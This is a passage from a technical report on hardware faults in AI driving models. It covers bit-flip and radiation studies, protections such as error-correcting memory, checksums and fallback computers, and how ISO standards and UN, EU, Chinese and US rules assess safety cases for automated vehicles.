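Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers of a data-centre GPU while it ran six language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. In 4,000 runs per model, a single flip caused a crash or a silent error (a wrong output without a crash) 21.7% of the time on average, and eight flips did so 85.6% of the time. Crashes were much more common than silent errors. When the flip hit a lower mantissa bit, about 17% of runs crashed and fewer than 1% ended in a silent error. Flipping the highest exponent bit raised the silent error rate to 23.4% for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. These percentages cover only faults that hit a register in use,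 so they do not give a failure rate per hour.

The likelihood that an error changed the model's answer also depended on the layer where it appeared. Fewer than about 2% of errors in a normalisation layer did so, compared with 3% to 6% in the attention and feed-forward layers and, for one model, more than 18% in the final output layer.

Neutron beams test the hardware more realistically. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, irradiated a low-power Google chip for 266 hours while it ran six image classifiers. One minute in the beam delivered as many neutrons as 1,844 years of natural exposure. Most silent errors changed the class probabilities without changing the chosen class. Class changes were more common when the error occurred in patch embedding, the first step, which turns parts of the image into tokens. There, 15%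 of silent errors changed the class in the smaller standard model and 20% in the larger one. Later layers add their results to a copy of their input, which dilutes an error, but patch embedding has no such copy. Because patch embedding is a small part of the computation, running it twice would add little computation overall.

The larger of those two models had 5.3 times the silent-error rate of the smaller one. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) instead measured the share of flipped bits a model tolerates, which tended to be higher in larger models. Both results can hold because a large model may survive each fault better but uses more circuits and memory that a particle can hit. The flipped-bit study also found the first transformer layer especially sensitive, followed by the feed-forward parts of middle and later layers.

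### A driving model with flipped weights

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. Openpilot's network combines camera, radar and GPS data to predict the car's path. The researchers flipped two bits in the network's weights at a risky moment, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead, and ran 400 simulated drives for each method of choosing the bits.

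| Flipped bits | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Two random weights | 0% | 0% |
| Two of the 20 most influential weights | 1.5% | 0% |
| Worst bits found by a search | 24.5% | 61.0% |

Random flips caused no collisions in 400 drives, so the true collision rate for such flips is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. However, the random flips hit only sign bits, while the search mostly chose exponent and sign bits, so the comparison probably understates the danger of a truly random flip. The worst-case result shows that flipping two bits can cause a crash, but radiation would have to hit the right pair among more than 53 billion.

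Robot-control models show the same contrast. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that hundreds of random bit flips were harmless, while a few selected ones disabled the model. But *Rotated Robustness* (2026) injected random flips into a small language model and found rare cases in which its output collapsed. Flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce some of these collapses, and an average over random faults can easily miss such a bit.

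Flipping weights in software also leaves out faults in the chip's own circuits. *FaultGene* (2026) comes closer to these faults with a test bench where driving software runs on real hardware and controls a simulated car while tools flip register bits in the processor and the GPU.

### What 8-bit numbers change

Quantising a model to 8-bit integers to fit a car's computer also limits the error a flipped bit can cause, because integers have no exponent. If the integers from −127 to 127 represent weights from −1 to 1, then 0.2 is stored as 25. Flipping the highest bit gives −103, or about −0.81. This error is large, but far smaller than the roughly 10³⁷ that a flipped exponent bit can cause in a floating-point weight.

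*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) supports this with physical tests on convolutional networks, in which electromagnetic pulses disturbed the hardware. The accuracy of the 32-bit versions fell almost to the level of random guessing. The 8-bit versions offered the best balance of accuracy and resilience, although damage to the first or last layers of one network still badly degraded them.

Some quantised transformers benefit more than others. In the 2025 sensitivity study, the share of flipped bits that 8-bit models could tolerate varied by several orders of magnitude between models. The collapses in *Rotated Robustness* also occurred with 8-bit weights. The chip also adds up the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit register, where a flip can still cause a very large error.

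Quantisation also introduces small errors into every frame, which can lead to failures such as the phantom pedestrian described earlier. To limit these errors, Pitale and colleagues suggest keeping critical parts of the model at 8 bits and reducing only the others to 4.

### Protecting memory and arithmetic

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each line of stored data. The usual version corrects one flipped bit per line and detects two. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, report that the check bits take up 12.5% more memory for 64-bit lines and 7% more for 128-bit lines. They tested two very small vision transformers with 32-bit and 16-bit weights. Without protection, average accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than six flips in the whole model. With error correction, accuracy stayed high at rates up to one flip per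 100,000 bits, or about 1,800 flips in the 32-bit version.

The paper also proposes a protection with less overhead, which stores two copies of each weight's highest exponent bit in its two lowest mantissa bits, where changes hardly affect the result. A majority vote among the original bit and its two copies corrects a flip. This method needs no extra memory and worked better than standard error correction at high fault rates. Combining the two methods kept the models working with up to 20,000 flips.

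The computer would detect the double flips in the openpilot tests but could not correct them. It could reload the affected weight from a clean copy, but the car needs another source of steering and braking commands if it has to stop using the model in the meantime.

Memory protection does not cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. In neutron tests cited by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, error correction reduced silent errors on GPUs but did not eliminate them, and it sometimes increased crashes. Small control processors often use lockstep to catch calculation errors. Two cores execute the same instructions, and a comparator stops them if their results differ. Doing the same for a whole GPU would require much more computation. Tung and colleagues put the computational overhead at two times for detecting errors by duplication and three times for correcting them by triplication.

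Range checks require less computation. Engineers record the largest values that each layer produces in normal operation, and the software replaces any value far outside that range. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* tested a method of this type on 12 vision transformers, using more than 70 hours of neutron-beam data. The method corrected 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time.

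That result concerns temporary faults. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. About half were zeros, and only 1% were infinite or not valid numbers. Fewer than 40% of the remaining errors affected a single bit. A check for extreme values would miss the zeros, which later layers might process as an empty road. Tests that inject only single-bit flips therefore provide little evidence about a damaged chip.

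Checksums can catch errors within the normal range. Suppose two tokens with two features each pass through a small layer of weights:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

Engineers add up each row of the weight matrix in advance, which gives 11 and 15, and store these sums as an extra column. For the second token, the outputs must add up to 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which matches 43 + 50. If a flipped bit turns 50 into 114, the sum is 157 and the software repeats the calculation. Because the row sums come from the original weights, the check also reveals a weight that has since changed. For a layer with 512 outputs, the extra column adds about 0.2% to the multiplications, plus the work of adding up the results.

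*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested checksums on 8-bit matrix products in a GPU. The checksums detected all 20 single-bit faults, and the software repaired every one. But errors of +64 and −64 in the same row would cancel in a simple sum, and one of the study's two schemes missed all ten injected error patterns that stayed within one row. Checksums on floating-point numbers must also allow for rounding, so they can miss small errors.

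Softmax is not a matrix product, so it needs a check other than a checksum. *Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines checksums for the matrix products with range checks for softmax and other nonlinear steps.

Running the whole model twice and comparing the answers checks every step, but it doubles the computing time. *BEVFusion* took 119 milliseconds per run, so two runs would take 238 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 8.6 metres. A second run on the same chip also repeats any error caused by a flipped bit in a weight or a permanently damaged circuit, so the two answers may agree and both be wrong.

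Developers can also train a model to tolerate faults, much as modality dropout prepares it for a missing sensor. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) sets random blocks of four numbers to zero in the inputs to a transformer's matrix products, with probability up to 20%. This simulates hardware that detects an error and discards its last few steps, so the method depends on the hardware detecting the fault.

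### When the main computer stops

None of these protections keeps the car under control if the main computer loses power or crashes. The car then needs a second computer that can perceive the road and operate the steering and brakes. Crashes are a particular concern because they outnumbered silent errors in the GPU tests.

NVIDIA claims in its safety report that its DRIVE platform offers diversity and redundancy in computing hardware, sensors and software, and that carmakers can add hardware modules for higher levels of automation. Its "three-computer solution" consists of one computer for training the model, one for simulation and one in the car, so the first two cannot take over if the third fails. After a computer failure, one of NVIDIA's two driving stacks could keep running only if the carmaker ran them on separate computers.

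If one board failed in Mobileye's planned two-board Chauffeur system, the other would still have a view of the road. Whether the car could stop safely also depends on each board having its own power and its own connection to the brakes and steering.

A full duplicate of the main computer uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat. Suppose the main computer draws 400 watts and an electric car uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres. In city traffic at 25 km/h, driving takes 3.75 kilowatts on average, so a second such computer would add about 11% to consumption, while a 60-watt fallback would add less than 2%. Nearly all this power becomes heat. If both computers share a coolant pump, its failure could make both overheat or force both to run more slowly while the car is moving.

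The fallback also has to be running before the main computer fails. If it started only after the failure, loading a billion 8-bit weights from storage at one gigabyte per second would take one second, during which a car at 130 km/h would travel 36 metres without guidance. The fallback would also start with no record of the vehicles around the car.

| Arrangement | Main cost | After a silent error | After losing the main computer |
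|---|---|---|---|
| One computer with internal checks | Some memory and time | Often repairs it | No control |
| Same model run twice on one chip | Double computing time | Detects passing faults | No control |
| Same model on two computers | Double power and heat | Detects a difference | Second computer can keep driving |
| Smaller model on a second computer | Moderate power and heat | May notice a missed object | Second computer can stop the car |

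Only the last two arrangements can bring the car to a stop, and only if the second computer has separate power and cooling, direct access to enough sensors, and its own route to the steering and brakes. A smaller model, unlike a second copy of the main model, could make different mistakes, as long as its developers do not train it to imitate the main one. It also has less to do, since it only needs to follow the road, detect obstacles and stop.

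While the main computer is working, the smaller fallback model can also check its output. If a flipped bit erases a pedestrian from the main model's output but the fallback model still detects the pedestrian, the car can slow down before the system identifies which computer is wrong.

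## What AI standards and vehicle regulations would accept as evidence

A manufacturer that adds a second computer to a car must still show that the whole car is safe enough for the road. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while newer standards cover hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a pedestrian hidden by fog or a type of scooter that the network never learned to recognise. These newer standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Governments are adding binding rules, but most let the manufacturer choose how to demonstrate safety.

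### Hazards in a car that works as designed

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn such weaknesses into dangerous behaviour. For example, a camera encoder may be poor at distinguishing a pale coat from a bright background, and low sun may then cause the system to miss a pedestrian.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazard, engineers improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by limiting speed in fog, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot test directly for unknown hazards, so they have to search for them by driving and simulation until they can argue that few remain.

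The Good-Turing estimate can help with that argument. If test cars record 2,000 difficult situations, and 40 of them are each the only example of their type, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is about 40/2,000, or 2%. The estimate depends on how engineers sort situations into types, holds only for similar roads and weather, and does not measure how dangerous the new type would be.

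A fused model makes the search harder because each sensor loss creates a new version of every scenario. Test drives often include fog but rarely fog just after a LiDAR failure. Engineers would have to create most such combinations of driving conditions and sensor failures deliberately.

### Requirements for a trained model

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. It covers safety requirements, training data, architecture, testing, and monitoring after sale. ISO already lists this publicly available specification (PAS) as due for revision.

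The document relies on an assurance argument that the manufacturer writes for its own project. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one document to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document focuses on machine learning in general rather than on particular methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer therefore cannot expect it to show whether attention is a suitable arbiter or whether two encoders are independent enough.

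The guidance applies to AI that drives the car and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. Waymo's AI-based validation layer and the network that estimates camera reliability in *UP-Fuse* would count as safety mechanisms and would need their own requirements, data and tests.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. In it, a network finds road signs in camera images. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, then divide by the number it should encounter. If they allowed one miss and expected 500 signs, the car could miss 0.2% of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames the network must get right. The resulting requirements are:

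- The network must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. At ten frames per second it records 58 frames, and the first requirement allows the network to miss about three of them. Testers need to check each sign separately, because a network that missed every twentieth sign completely would also average 95% across all signs. The second requirement would still allow a false sign about every ten seconds, so downstream software has to wait until the sign is detected in several frames before it brakes. Waiting filters out random errors, but it doesn't help when a billboard looks like a stop sign in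 every frame.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The developers must justify this threshold, since a single average can hide a failure to meet one of the requirements. The network must also reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. The data must include every combination that can occur in reality. If all of them could, one image of each combination for each of the 43 types of sign would require about 74,000 images, while the example dataset has about 52,000. The developers fill gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

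People who did not develop the network assemble the final test data and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers must report such a limit to the team responsible for the whole car, which can then require the car to slow down or stop in thicker fog.

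The example covers one camera network and leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262. For the Munich design, developers would also have to vary the state of the sensors. Testing four states (all sensors working, cameras lost, LiDAR lost and radar lost) would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912, before counting dirty or misaligned sensors. Some requirements would be impossible to meet in some states. For example, the car cannot read a traffic light without cameras. The developers would have to report that limit, and the car would need a plan for stopping before the next junction.

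ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to assess differences between the computer they develop on and the one in the car. Test results for a full-precision model therefore do not automatically apply to the quantised version that runs in customers' cars.

### Standards for the complete driving system

The AI specification leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to other standards, including ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on designing and testing automated driving systems. According to ISO, an annex to ISO/TS 5083 applies the AI guidance to these systems.

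UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. Koopman, who proposed the actor-and-checker pattern for cars, led its drafting. A manufacturer could use the standard to find gaps in its argument for a fused model, but not to determine an acceptable miss rate.

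### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, known as WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two parallel texts. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, describes how they differ in law:

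- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries write into their own law. It works whether a country approves cars before sale or lets manufacturers certify them.
- UN Regulation No. 185 provides for type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before sale. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027.

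The rules require an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures a company uses to control safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its simulations are credible. It must also monitor its cars after sale and record safety-related data. It collects the evidence in a safety case. A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

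Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, reports that the text sets no numerical performance requirements and does not require any particular technology. Requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" describe an outcome. A fused transformer, three separate channels or cameras alone could all qualify if the evidence were good enough.

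What a car must do after a failure depends on whether somebody can take over. AUTOCRYPT explains that ADSF-1 systems have a fallback user who must resume driving on request, while ADSF-2 systems have none. If that user doesn't respond, an ADSF-1 car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. An ADSF-2 car must reach that condition without asking anyone to take over.

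Where the car may stop is still under discussion. In September 2026 Canada proposed that manufacturers list the possible resting positions, such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, and that the system actively select one. A British paper from the same month raised questions about how to define the condition and assess its risk. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both. As Stolte and colleagues argued, a stopped car is not necessarily safe, so the safety case would have to justify each position.

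Guidance on applying the rules is due for adoption in March 2027. One proposed passage, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers the failures manufacturers must report, including a loss of redundancy and reduced computing capability. To comply, a car would have to record that its LiDAR had stopped contributing, even if the fused model compensated so well that no passenger noticed.

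The rules do not yet specify how to examine a large learned model. In October Japan proposed a step-by-step review of systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task. It was concerned that such systems offer limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is difficult to find. The group responsible for the second phase holds its first meeting from 7 to 11 December and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

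The Netherlands prefers to regulate how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid test procedures for specific AI products and a new approval for each model update. However, retraining a sensor-fusion model could weaken its ability to drive without one sensor while leaving its normal driving unchanged, so the company's procedures would have to include repeating the sensor-loss tests.

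Suppliers may eventually get their systems approved separately from the car. Britain suggests that this could avoid repeated assessments, but warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A model that fuses sensor data would still need some tests in each car, because the sensors may be in different positions.

### European, Chinese and American law

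In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It treats malfunctions and functional insufficiencies as separate sources of risk, much as the ISO standards do. It gives low sun that dazzles cameras as an example of a critical scenario a car must handle.

Under the European rules, the system must diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the entire driving task. If it can, it must respond safely to the fault; otherwise, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Even if a manufacturer argued that its fused model could drive without LiDAR, the car would still have to detect the loss and make that evaluation, so a model that only adjusted its attention weights would not be enough.

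The car must stop in the safest possible place, allowing for traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car needs 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, or 9 seconds and 163 metres from 130 km/h. Perception must keep working for at least that long, and longer if the car must first change lanes.

The European and UN texts also use different benchmarks. The European Commission considers risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver, who presumably crashes less often than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's and Tesla's comparisons with human drivers in general therefore do not by themselves show that their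 cars meet the UN benchmark.

Driverless vehicles have entered the European market under a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* begins to lift this limit, but only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

China took part in drafting the UN texts and is preparing a national regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. XPeng received approval for demonstration rides in Guangzhou with a robotaxi that has no LiDAR, so local trials do not require it.

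The United States has no federal regulation for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general federal safety standards, and the regulator NHTSA can investigate defects once the vehicles are on the road. In January NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global text, but Sidley expects the United States "almost certainly" will not adopt it into its regulations.

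NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, with possible chapters on safety cases and advanced testing, and will take comments until July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a parallel effort, including 14 final rules published on 3 June, to remove outdated regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. For now, a company can sell a car with a fused model without submitting a federal safety case, though states can restrict where it drives, as California did with Waymo.

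### A safety case for the shared latent space

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a level 4 city car that uses the Munich design at up to 50 km/h. Its top claim might be that no single failure, whether of one sensor type or of the computer that combines the sensor data, exposes people to unreasonable risk before the car reaches a mitigated risk condition. The manufacturer would have to show separately that the car is safe when everything works. The table lists five sub-claims and the state of the public evidence for each.

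| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a failed or degraded sensor in time to respond | Detection delays and false alarms for each kind of damage | Good methods for missing signals, weak results for fog and glare |
| The remaining sensors show the car what it must avoid until it stops | Tests in which each sensor fails while the model is driving | Mostly detection scores on recorded data |
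| No plausible single cause defeats several sensor paths | Dependent-failure analysis, and joint miss rates in each condition | Overlap between separate detectors, but no analysis of this design |
| An error or crash in the fusion computer does not leave the car without control | Fault injection into the actual model, and a working path outside it | Protection tested mainly on other models |
| The car reaches an acceptable resting position | Stops on tracks and roads, including with weakened brakes or steering | Company statements and general design methods |

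For the first sub-claim, the manufacturer would need to state the longest acceptable delay for each kind of damage and show that the car meets it. That is much easier for a missing signal than for fog.

The second sub-claim needs a requirement as specific as the one for stop signs, which could be "With any one sensor type missing, the model shall detect a pedestrian on the planned path in 95% of frames within 40 metres." In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 30 metres to stop, which leaves 10 metres, or about seven frames at ten per second, to confirm the detection. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all seven frames would be below one in a billion. But a person in dark clothing may be hard to detect in every frame, so the requirement should also limit how many frames in a row the model may miss. The published scores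 for sensor loss do not show whether any fused model would pass.

The third sub-claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to this: the manufacturer has examined a stated list of shared causes of failure, such as fog, labels and calibration, and has limited the effect of each. The manufacturer should not claim complete independence, because camera and LiDAR detectors often miss the same objects.

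The Munich design cannot support the fourth sub-claim without a separate fallback computer. If the fallback perceives the road without the fused model, it would also strengthen the first three sub-claims, because the car could stay safe in some cases where the model fails to handle a lost sensor.

The manufacturer also has to divide the permitted risk among the sub-claims. If the earlier limit of one mishandled sensor failure in 10,000 is split equally among late detection, a missed obstacle and an unsafe stop, each may occur in only one failure in 30,000. After every retraining, the manufacturer would have to renew the evidence that depends on the model. Tests of the brakes, the power supply and any encoder the developers had kept frozen would remain valid.

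### How far to trust the manufacturer's argument

Supporters of safety cases value their flexibility. A regulation based on separate channels might ban a fused model even if it proved safer, and a rule that required LiDAR would exclude Tesla's cars regardless of their safety record. Sidley notes that the UN approach lets companies adapt their compliance work to different legal systems. The carmakers' international association also welcomed the texts for bridging them.

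Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, sees value in safety cases but warns that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent review. It told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The proposed UN guidance gives some grounds for this concern. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" benchmark, and no method would count as better than another. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still judge the same miss rate differently.

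The objection is strongest in the United States, where no federal authority has to examine the argument before sale. Under type approval, an authority does examine it, but how well depends on whether the authority has enough expertise and access to the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British review also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

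Data collected after deployment can reveal weaknesses in a safety argument. Consumer Reports wants companies to report system failures, emergency stops and the use of remote assistance along with miles driven, because crash counts are hard to interpret without the distance. Near misses can provide an earlier warning. The European Commission tested possible indicators on human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. For a model that fuses data from several sensors, it would also be useful to record the same indicators just after a sensor fails.

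Fixed tests offer another check on the manufacturer's judgement. In a Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. Europe's valet-parking rules include such a test for a narrow setting. The approval authority sets the pass criteria, and testers place the smallest object the car must detect at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or on a ramp.

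An authority could repeat such a test with one sensor switched off. Eight locations and four sensor states would give 32 runs, enough to expose a model like the original *BEVFusion*, which detected almost nothing without LiDAR. But if the car passed all 32, the authority could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 9% of comparable cases. Showing that the car meets the limit of one mishandled failure in 10,000 would still require the much larger set of simulated runs described earlier, and an outside assessor would have to check those too.
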